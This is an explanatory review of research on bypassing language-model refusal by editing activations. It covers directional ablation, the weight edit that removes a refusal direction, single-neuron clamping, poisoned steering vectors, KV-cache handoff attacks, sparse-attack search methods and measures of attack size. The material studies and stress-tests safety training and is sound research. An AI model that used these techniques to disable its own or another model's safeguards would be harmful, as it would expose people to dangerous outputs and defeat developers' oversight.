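# How fragile safety training is to sparse changes in a model's activations

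## What happens inside a model when it refuses, and how is that tested?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It does this by adjusting the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training. When the model processes a request, it uses the weights and the text to compute temporary numbers called activations. Whether the model refuses depends on these activations.

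It isn't obvious how many of a model's activations refusal depends on. If it depends on a great many, altering a few should have little effect, but if it depends on a handful, altering those could turn refusal off and leave the model's other abilities intact. Research on this question studies sparse perturbations, which change only a few activations but can change each one by any amount. The answer matters most where outsiders can access a model's internals, which is possible in more situations than one might expect.

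### From a request to a refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at each layer in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

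h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector at one token can reflect words that appeared much earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then transforms each token's vector separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes this division of labour. Both blocks only add to the stream, so its content at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. An experimenter can therefore change one contribution and let the remaining layers run as usual on the result.

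A chat model wraps each request in a template whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Attention carries information from the whole request to these tokens, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues look for refusal there (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Safety training raises the probability of openings such as "I'm sorry" when the request is harmful. The model adds each new token to the text and repeats the computation, so an apologetic opening makes further refusal likely.

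According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the usual training methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer human raters prefer, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Both score the model's text and set no target for its activations, so the objective itself does not favour spreading refusal over many activations or concentrating it in a few.

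Coordinates and neurons are two easily confused kinds of activation. A coordinate is one entry of the residual-stream vector, while a neuron is one hidden unit inside an MLP block. The block expands the stream into a much larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back. In notation lightly adapted from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, a = u·x, and adds g(a)w to the stream, where g is the nonlinear function and u and w are fixed vectors. (In the gated blocks of many recent models, the unit's value is a product of two such sums.) Since w generally has nonzero entries at many coordinates, changing one neuron changes a single number inside the block and then a large part of the residual stream. Models also have many more neurons than coordinates. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety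 Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports between hundreds of thousands and over two million neurons in the models tested.

A single neuron can also be expected to mean more than a single coordinate of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives each neuron's axis a distinct role in the computation. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. No comparable operation singles out the residual stream's coordinates, so in principle a concept could lie along any direction there, spread over all of them. In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched individual coordinates of one language model with those of others. The matched pairs correlated at 0.27 on average, against 0.25 after a random rotation of the axes.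 This gap is tiny, but it appeared in every pair of models. The best rotation they could find gave a far higher correlation than either. The small gap gives some reason to expect an attack on a few coordinates to work, though less reason than there is for neurons.

### Four ways to intervene

Recording a model's activations can show that they differ between harmful and harmless requests, but not that the difference causes refusal. To test that, researchers change activations partway through the computation and check whether the reply changes. Studies in this literature mainly use four interventions. They can be compared using a toy vector h = (3, 1, 2) and a direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) of length 1.

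| Intervention | Rule | Result for h = (3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector (steering) | h + r | (3.6, 1.8, 2) |
| Directional ablation | h − (r·h)r | (1.44, −1.08, 2) |
| Zeroing a unit | first entry becomes 0 | (0, 1, 2) |
| Fixing a unit at a chosen value | first entry becomes 5, whatever it was | (5, 1, 2) |

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, and that vector is usually a difference in means. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged each group's activations at a given layer and token, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this vector moves the activations for a harmless request towards the harmful average. The shift is the same whatever the activations were beforehand.

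Directional ablation removes the component of h along r. Since r·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6, ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0) and leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2), for which r·h′ = 0. The third coordinate stays the same because ablation can only change coordinates where r is nonzero. The size of the change also depends on h. Ablation leaves a vector with no component along r unchanged, whereas steering would move it like any other vector.

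Arditi and colleagues report that removing a single direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal in 13 chat models. They remove it at every layer and every token, and a direction estimated from real prompts will normally have a nonzero entry at almost every coordinate. The intervention therefore changes a very large share of the residual stream, even though it targets only one direction.

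Zeroing a coordinate is directional ablation along that coordinate's axis. With r = (1, 0, 0), the formula returns (0, 1, 2). Zeroing a neuron deletes its contribution g(a)w from the stream. Fixing a neuron at a constant c, which Kazemi and colleagues do at every token of the prompt and the answer, replaces that contribution with cw. This adds (c − g(a))w to the stream at that layer, so fixing one neuron steers along its output vector by an amount that depends on the value g(a) it would otherwise have had.

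Zeroing a unit and fixing its value therefore provide different evidence. Zeroing removes what the unit was contributing, while fixing it far outside its usual range shows what it can do when forced. A neuron that plays little part in ordinary refusals might still, at an extreme value, push the stream into a state that refusals rarely follow. Kazemi and colleagues warn that a large constant can take the neuron well outside the range the model learned to work with, making the output somewhat less coherent. An attacker can ignore this distinction, but anyone who wants to conclude that refusal is located in a particular neuron should account for it.

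Barez and colleagues call a set of components necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone, with everything else set to reference values. When a paper reports that an edit is sufficient to bypass refusal, it makes a weaker claim, that the edit is enough to disrupt refusal. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any such result with the same intervention on random components of matched size, and checking that unrelated behaviours remain intact. They add that a successful intervention is evidence of causal influence but may work through several features at once, or through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

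### Who can change a model's activations

All of this requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. Ordinary chatbot users can only send and receive text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that anyone with the weights can modify the model as they like and disable any filter shipped with it, and that the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. They give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month.

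People with access to a model's weights can already remove its refusals by fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open text models have been fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning needs training examples and an optimisation run, whereas Arditi and colleagues point out that their method needs no gradient-based optimisation and no examples of harmful answers. They also show that editing the weights once has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction at every step, so people can run and share the edited model like any other. The simplicity of the edit makes misuse easier. Unlike fine-tuning, it also shows how much of the original computation the refusal needed.

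The operator of a hosted model has the same access to every request it serves. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assumes that the provider controls all of the serving software, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that hosted services offer no cryptographic proof that they run the model they name. Both papers study degraded or substituted models, and neither documents an operator suppressing refusals. The tools for doing so are ordinary, though. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM, a popular engine for serving models, that steers the activations of chosen layers during generation and accepts different settings for each request. The plug-in is intended for benign steering, such as improving instruction-following.

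Access also extends to anyone who supplies a component that feeds vectors into a model. Such a component can replace the input. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked open models by optimising the vectors that normally stand for input tokens, and found this more efficient at getting past safety training than text attacks or fine-tuning. A component can also be an add-on. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, consider users who download a steering vector for a harmless purpose, such as making a model answer in lowercase, along with the example texts that produced it. The attack swaps 4–6% of the tokens in those texts, mostly for near-synonyms, so that the resulting vector also suppresses refusal. A user who checked that the vector followed from the texts would find nothing wrong. Across eight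 combinations of model and purpose, the poisoned vectors let through 20–55% of harmful requests, while clean vectors stayed below 11% in seven of the eight.

A newer way to bypass refusal uses the data that models pass to each other. In some multi-agent systems, one model sends another its key-value cache, the stored attention data for text it has already processed, instead of a written message. A learned mapper translates the cache, and the receiving model answers from vectors it did not compute itself. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this handoff on three model families. Transfer alone raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 24.6 percentage points between models of the same family, and attacks that needed no training or search raised it by up to 69.2 points. Neither altered the receiving model. Replacing the cache changes nearly everything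 the receiving model attends to, so these results are relevant to who has access but provide little evidence about how small a change would be enough to bypass refusal.

### What counts as a successful attack

Experiments usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, or another language model with written instructions. The rate means little unless it is compared with the model's rate before the intervention, and small test sets make it noisy. JailbreakBench, a common choice, has 100 requests, so a measured rate of 50% has a sampling error of about ten points either way.

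The larger difficulty is that a reply can avoid refusing and still give no harmful help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for an attack that simply translated requests into Scots Gaelic. They found the outputs generally vacuous or incoherent; the full replies to a request about explosives, for example, contained nothing anyone could act on. Their alternative scores each reply as

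score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A reply that complies in tone and contains nothing usable scores zero, just as a refusal does, while a list of refusal phrases would count it as a full success. On 1,361 replies that human labellers had rated from 0 to 1, phrase-matching overstated success by 0.48 on average and this rubric by 0.01.

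Phrase-matching can also err in the other direction. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model may apologize and then supply the harmful content, or steer away from the request without using a stock phrase. They count an attack as successful only if a language-model judge finds the reply both non-refusing and coherent, and they separately check replies with a classifier that flags unsafe text. Arditi and colleagues likewise report both a refusal score and a safety score.

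Coherence is especially important to check when an attack changes activations, because a clumsy edit can damage the model's ability to write, and garbled text contains no refusals. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) did not use the success rate in the first round of their search for refusal-related components, partly because incoherent outputs inflate it. A high success rate is much more informative when there is also evidence that the edited model still performs normally on ordinary tasks.

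Researchers must also decide whether a coherent, compliant reply counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates instruction compliance, whether the model did what the request asked, from harmful consequence, whether the output could plausibly hurt anyone. A model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke has complied, but nobody is likely to be misled. The paper's labelling rule depends on severity. For weapons or hacking, a set of steps counts even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. Of the 76 papers reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness. Eight judges can also disagree about identical replies.

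For these reasons, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The experimental set-up can affect the success rate as much as the judge does. When Arditi and colleagues built their ablation into the weights of Llama-2 7B, the success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and 79.9% without it, using the same edit and judge. Someone running the model on their own hardware can delete the system prompt, so the higher figure better indicates what they could achieve.

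## How is the size of a sparse perturbation measured?

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how large a change produced it. Suppose one edit changes every activation in a model, another changes only three, and both suppress refusal 80% of the time. Only the second would show that refusal depends on very few activations. Researchers have long measured the size of perturbations to image classifiers, and most of their measures also work for activations, though applying them requires accounting for layers and tokens.

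### Three measures of size

Let δ be the change to a vector, meaning the new vector minus the old one. Three measures of δ are in common use:

- L0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero.
- L2 is the ordinary length of δ, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest absolute change to any single entry.

These measures can rank the same two changes differently by size. For the toy vector h = (3, 1, 2) and direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) used earlier, three of the interventions compare as follows.

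| Intervention | δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding r (steering) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ablating r | (−1.56, −2.08, 0) | 2 | 2.6 | 2.08 |
| Zeroing the first entry | (−3, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Zeroing one entry is the smallest change by L0 and the largest by the other two measures. Sparse perturbations often follow this pattern, because a change confined to a few entries usually has to be large in each one.

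L0 also depends on what counts as one entry. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a colour pixel once even if the attack alters its red, green and blue values, so a count of individual values could be three times as high. For activations, an experimenter might likewise count coordinates, neurons or whole vectors.

### A linear example

The measures are easiest to compare when the decision is linear. Suppose a model refuses while the score w·x is positive, and the score is currently m, the margin. An attacker may change each coordinate of x by at most ε. Moving coordinate i by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, whatever happens to the other coordinates. The attacker should therefore start with the largest weights and stop at the smallest k for which

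ε × (sum of the k largest |wᵢ|) ≥ m

With m = 1 and ε = 1, we can compare two weight vectors of length 1. One has 10,000 equal weights of 0.01. The other has four weights of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere.

| | 10,000 weights of 0.01 | Four weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change that removes the margin | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest L∞ change, if every coordinate may move | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Fewest coordinates, if each may move by 1 | 100 | 2 |
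| Change needed if only one coordinate may move | 100 | 2 |

The two models are equally robust by L2. The first is fifty times as robust as the second by the number of coordinates changed, but fifty times as fragile by L∞, because 10,000 tiny changes add up. Calling a model robust therefore means little without specifying the measure.

The example also shows roughly how much it would help to spread a decision over more coordinates. If a unit vector has s equal weights, each weight is 1/√s, and the attacker must change about (m/ε)√s coordinates. If the decision uses 100 times as many coordinates, the attacker has to change only ten times as many. This is still an improvement, but it also makes the decision more vulnerable to small dense perturbations.

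In a linear model with no limit on ε, changing any single coordinate with a nonzero weight is enough, so the L0 count would always be 1. Language models are not linear, so one coordinate may not be enough. But a report that one coordinate was enough is much more informative if it also includes how far that coordinate had to move.

### Finding the smallest sparse attack

For a classifier that gives input x the label c(x), the smallest sparse attack solves this problem:

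minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) and l ≤ x + δ ≤ u

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the L0 count, and l and u are the lowest and highest values each entry may take, such as 0 and 255 for a pixel.

In the linear case, sorting the weights solves the problem. In a neural network, the effect of changing one coordinate depends on which others have changed, so an attacker can't score them separately and add up the results. Trying every combination is impractical because there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten coordinates out of 4,096. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied whether flipping at most k values in an input of zeros and ones could change a model's output. They proved that this question can be answered in polynomial time for a linear classifier but is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive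 values and turn negative ones into zero. A method that is efficient for every such network is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would mean that P = NP.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be much easier to attack. Still, a search that succeeds by changing 50 coordinates gives only an upper bound on the smallest number needed, since a better search might need only 20. Nor can we conclude that a model is safe because a search fails.

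Practical attacks solve an easier problem. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimises L1, the sum of the absolute changes, instead of L0. When the boundary is flat, the smallest change by L1 that crosses it alters only the coordinate with the largest weight, because each unit of change has the most effect there. Minimising L1 therefore tends to produce sparse solutions, and the problem is tractable because it is convex.

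SparseFool first uses an existing L2 attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary around that point as flat. It then moves the coordinate with the largest weight until the input reaches the boundary. If the coordinate hits its limit first, the method moves on to the one with the next largest weight. Real boundaries are only approximately flat, so the method repeats these steps until the label changes.

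The limits on each coordinate are essential. An earlier L1 attack fooled an ImageNet classifier on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values fell outside the valid range. When Modas and colleagues clipped them back into range, the success rate dropped to 13%. SparseFool, which keeps every value in range, fooled four ImageNet classifiers on every image by changing a median of 0.14–0.29% of the pixels. Setting the same number of randomly chosen pixel values to their extremes fooled these classifiers on only 10–18% of images, so the choice of pixels mattered a great deal.

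Attacks that directly minimise the number of changed pixels can do better than SparseFool, which does not. Croce and Hein try extreme values for each pixel separately, rank the results, and then test random combinations that favour the highest-ranked changes. On CIFAR-10, whose small colour images have 1,024 pixels each, their attack needed a median of 2 pixels and SparseFool needed 12. On larger images the medians were 50 and 101, although their attack succeeded only 93% of the time and SparseFool ran about 55 times faster. Each comparison used the same network for both attacks, so the whole difference came from the search. Comparing two language models by the number of coordinates needed to break them therefore requires equally good searches on both.

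Later attacks also limit how far each coordinate may move from its original value. Modas and colleagues found that a limit of about 25 on a scale of 255 barely increased the number of pixels the attack had to change. Croce and Hein set a separate limit for each pixel according to how much the image varies around it, so a pixel in grass may change more than a pixel in a clear sky. In one of their illustrations, an unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels, and two attacks with per-pixel limits changed 2.7%. Comparing sparse attacks therefore requires both the number of pixels changed and the limit on each change.

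Defences are also specific to a measure. Croce and Hein tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 while letting an attacker change ten pixels of each image. A standard network still labelled 2.2% of the images correctly, compared with 10.8% for a network trained on L∞ perturbations and 46.0% for one trained on L0 perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, L∞ training gave no protection against their sparse attack.

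### Must a sparse attack exist?

Under some conditions, mathematics guarantees that sparse adversarial examples exist, whatever the classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem of this kind for inputs with n coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Three assumptions are needed:

- The classifier assigns a label to every possible input.
- It assigns the class in question to at most half of the space of inputs.
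- Real examples of that class follow a probability density that never exceeds some number U.

Draw a random example of the class. With probability at least

1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n)

the classifier either already gets it wrong or would change its answer if someone altered at most k coordinates, keeping each between 0 and 1.

If the examples are spread uniformly over the whole space, U = 1. With n = 10,000 and k = 300, the probability is above 99.9%, so changing 3% of the coordinates is almost always enough. The required k grows with the square root of n, as it grew with the square root of s in the linear example.

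The guarantee depends heavily on U, however. If examples of the class are uniform over half the range of each coordinate, the density is 2ⁿ, and the formula gives no information until k exceeds about 83% of the coordinates. Real images are far from uniform, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions, but acknowledge that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. They also point out that a classifier could escape the guarantee by labelling most of the space "don't know". Even where the guarantee holds, finding the sparse change may be computationally hard.

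The theorem does not apply directly to refusal, because activations have no fixed range and may cluster tightly for similar prompts. An edit can also push a language model out of refusal into nonsense rather than into a harmful answer, and this nonsense is the counterpart to "don't know". Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether refusal has a sparse weak point.

### What an attack on activations has to count

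Someone editing activations can intervene at many layers and on every token of the prompt and the reply, whereas an image attack changes one input once. The attack budget is the set of limits on how many units the edit changes, at how many layers and tokens, and how far it moves each one. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) specifies part of this budget as a list of generation steps, with one layer and one added vector for each step.

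Suppose a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation vector processes 200 tokens. Changing one coordinate at one layer and one token alters a single number. Changing that coordinate at every layer and token alters 6,400 numbers, yet a paper could fairly describe either edit as changing one coordinate. Editing the full vector everywhere alters about 26 million. These counts include only the numbers the attacker changes directly, though later layers carry the effects to many other activations, as they would for any change to the input.

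It also matters whether the attacker chooses new coordinates for each prompt. Image attacks usually pick new pixels for every image. A fixed set of coordinates that suppresses refusal across hundreds of prompts is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a different set for each prompt.

The magnitude of changes to activations needs a limit because extreme values may break the model. Image attackers often limit magnitude so that people won't notice the change, but nobody looks at activations in ordinary use. Since coordinates can differ in their normal range, a limit based on each coordinate's standard deviation on ordinary text is more meaningful than one absolute number. Croce and Hein's limits similarly follow the local variation in an image.

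Measurements of a perturbation's size should also include any damage to the model's other abilities. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) proposes that an intervention should produce the intended switch between two answers, leave other predictions unchanged, and be sparse. Its method multiplies a few activation vectors by learned numbers, for example to make a model complete "Rome is in" with "Italy" instead of "France". Each number rescales an entire vector, so an intervention with very few learned parameters can still change thousands of coordinates.

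Directional ablation has the same property. The change it makes can be written as

δ = −(r·h)r = −(rrᵀ)h

The matrix rrᵀ has rank one, so for every prompt the change δ is a multiple of the same vector r, but δ can still alter every coordinate. For example, if r has 4,096 equal entries of 1/64 and a prompt's activations have a component of 8 along r, ablation changes each coordinate by 0.125. The L0 size of this change is 4,096, its L2 size is 8 and its L∞ size is 0.125.

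Rotating the axes so that one of them lies along r would reduce the L0 size to 1 without changing the rank or the L2 size. L0 is the only one of these three measures that depends on which coordinates the model uses. Conversely, zeroing 50 coordinates has an L0 size of at most 50 but a rank of 50. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing one direction, which showed that a rank-one change was enough but not how many coordinates an attacker needs to change.

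### How much control a budget buys

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how far control over activations translates into control over text. The task was demanding: to make a model produce an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. Fort added a perturbation to the vectors of the first few tokens of a prompt, just after the model had converted those tokens into vectors, and optimised it until the model's most likely continuation matched the target. The results followed a simple law:

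t_max = κfa/n

- t_max is the length, in tokens, of the longest target the attack can force. Fort set it at the length where half of the attempts succeed.
- a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls.
- f is the fraction of coordinates in those vectors that the attacker may change.
- n is the number of different prompts, each with its own target, that a single perturbation must handle at once.
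- κ, the attack multiplier, is a constant for each model. It is the number of tokens that one fully controlled vector can force when n = 1.

Fort varied f in Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 coordinates, by restricting the attack to random subsets of a half, a quarter and an eighth of them. The results fell on the same line as those from varying a and n, and including them moved the estimate of κ only from 119 to 128. With an eighth of the coordinates, the attacker had about an eighth of the control. Since the subsets were random, forcing arbitrary text does not seem to require any special coordinates, though an attacker who picked the best ones might do better than the law predicts. Fort set no limit on the size of each change, so the budget covers only the number of tokens and coordinates.

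The law can also be written in bits. A vector of d coordinates stored with p bits each contains dp bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V requires log₂V bits. Fort defines the attack resistance χ as the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one bit of output:

χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

If every input bit controlled one output bit, χ would be 1. Fort's headline range is 16 to 25, and the individual estimates for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, run from 15 to 25. The estimates were higher for Microsoft's Phi-1.5 (27) and Phi-1 (49), and for a small model called TinyStories (29). Resistance therefore looks roughly constant within the Pythia family but not across families.

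As an example, take d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,000 and χ = 20. Since log₂(50,000) is about 15.6,

κ = (512 × 16) / (20 × 15.6) ≈ 26

This is close to the 24 that Fort measured for Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates. If the attacker can change only 5% of one vector, about 26 coordinates, then f = 0.05 and t_max is about 1.3 tokens. This figure is an extrapolation because 5% is smaller than an eighth.

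Attacks on activations are strong mainly because a vector contains so many numbers. When Fort replaced input tokens in Pythia-70M instead, it took about eight of them to force one output token. But replacing tokens was more efficient per bit of control, with a resistance of 8.3, compared with 21.7 for editing activations. The activation attack was just as strong with 100 tokens of unrelated text between the edited vector and the target. With 2,000 tokens in between it was weaker, but one vector could still force about eight output tokens.

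Pythia models have no safety training, and Fort did not test whether any model refused. Refusal should be easier to attack than exact text is to force, because forcing exact text means fixing about 16 bits for every token, while an attacker who wants a harmful answer would accept any of a vast number of wordings. If the law applied to refusal, a resistance of 20 would mean that controlling a single yes-or-no outcome takes 20 bits, slightly more than one 16-bit coordinate. But the attacker also needs the rest of the answer to be coherent and useful, which the law does not measure. The calculation is therefore a reason to test very small edits, but only weak evidence about whether they would work.

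### Later measurements

Later experiments measured nearly the same quantity in larger models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed a vector in front of a text and optimised the vector until the model could reproduce the text. They supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, rather than requiring the model to generate freely, and accepted 99% accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of random words.

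Their results support two parts of Fort's law. First, control grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B, one vector was enough for 512 tokens and sixteen were enough for 7,168, 14 times as many. Second, control grew with the number of coordinates. The vectors of Llama-3.1-8B have twice as many coordinates as those of Llama-3.2-1B, and one vector supplied almost exactly twice as much information about random text (4,541 bits against 2,265). At 16 bits per coordinate, this implies a resistance of about 14 for both Llama models. The same calculation gives 25 to 30 for three Pythia models, so resistance again varies more between families than within them.

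The number of coordinates is only part of the explanation. Pythia-2.8B has more coordinates than Pythia-1.4B, yet Fort measured a lower multiplier for it (105 against 128), and Kuratov and colleagues found that it could reproduce less text (128 tokens against 160). Depth also matters. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, briefly retrained it, and measured how much text one vector could force. The amount rose from 119 tokens with one layer to 625 with eight and 774 with all 36, while the number of coordinates stayed the same.

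The results also depend on the procedure. Tarasov and colleagues found that a model can score 99% accuracy and still fail completely, because the remaining errors cluster on the first two tokens. When the model has to continue from its own output, an early mistake makes the text after it wrong, and three Llama models reproduced less than 1% of the text this way. The researchers then required perfect reproduction and extended the target one token at a time, reaching an average of 430 tokens in Pythia-1.4B and 1,438 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Pythia figure is far above Fort's 128, but these texts came from books, which a model can partly predict without help. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) had models produce the whole text in a single pass rather than token by token. One learned vector could then force only one token, whereas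 two could force hundreds.

Tarasov and colleagues also measured how much this control harms the model's performance. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and placed a vector optimised to reproduce the passage in front of it. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the passage was still in the input. Guessing would score 25%. On a version of the MMLU knowledge test that required written answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero and the output contained no valid answers. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage came from the optimisation and not from the mere presence of an unfamiliar vector. Blocking the model's attention to the vector in the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy but progressively destroyed the vector's control over the text.

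## Is refusal one direction in activation space or several?

Removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal in many chat models, but later research has found several directions that can suppress it. Refusals range from declining to help with a crime to declining a question that makes no sense, and different kinds depend partly on different directions. Having several refusal directions does not necessarily make a model more robust, because removing just one can still stop it from refusing.

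### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, r, at every layer and at each template token after the request. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidate vectors. They tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and chose as the refusal direction the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

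They then tested the chosen direction on new requests by removing it and by adding it. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction made them answer many of these. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, while adding it tests whether it can trigger refusal, and a direction could easily pass only one of these tests.

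To compare their method with other attacks, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction r by editing the model's weights. They replaced every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. On 159 requests from the HarmBench test set, the attack success rate was 78–84% for three Qwen models, which had answered 7–10% of the requests when asked directly. For Llama-2 70B, it was 4% with the default system prompt and 63% without it, a gap as large as the one in the 7B model.

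The edit did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in all of these models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, so the test may partly measure the same caution that the edit removes.

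Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They expect that there are better ways to extract the direction, and they acknowledge that they don't know what it represents. It could be refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name.

### Searching for other directions

A difference in means gives only one vector for each layer and token, so it can't show whether very different vectors would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent towards three goals:

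- Removing the vector makes the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.
- Removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference in means and had milder side effects. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was 40% smaller on average. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 52.8% when the researchers removed the difference in means, but only to 56.7% when they removed the optimised direction. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues observed therefore came from their estimate of the direction rather than from suppressing refusal.

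Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. Take N vectors b₁, …, b_N, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The cone contains every nonzero combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

With b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would weaken refusal. A cone counts as a refusal cone only if every direction in it passes the removal and addition tests, including the infinitely many between the basis vectors.

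The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Cones with more dimensions were less reliable, since more of the sampled directions had low success rates. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activation vectors have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model) and so can contain more distinct directions.

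The number of refusal mechanisms may be higher or lower than five. The search used the same target answers for every direction, and the researchers produced those answers by intervening along the difference in means. This may have made it harder to find something entirely different. Five could also be too high, because an optimiser working with thousands of coordinates might find directions that disrupt refusal even though the model never uses them.

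### Orthogonal directions can still interact

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. If r·v = 0, removing an activation vector's component along v leaves its component along r unchanged at the point of the edit. Later layers may still use one component to compute the other, so orthogonality doesn't show that r and v control separate mechanisms.

A layer that adds the first entry of an activation vector to the second turns (3, 1, 2) into (3, 4, 2). If we zero the first entry beforehand, the edit doesn't directly change the second entry, but the layer now outputs (0, 1, 2), so the second entry ends up as 1 instead of 4. Removing one axis greatly weakened the other, even though the two are orthogonal.

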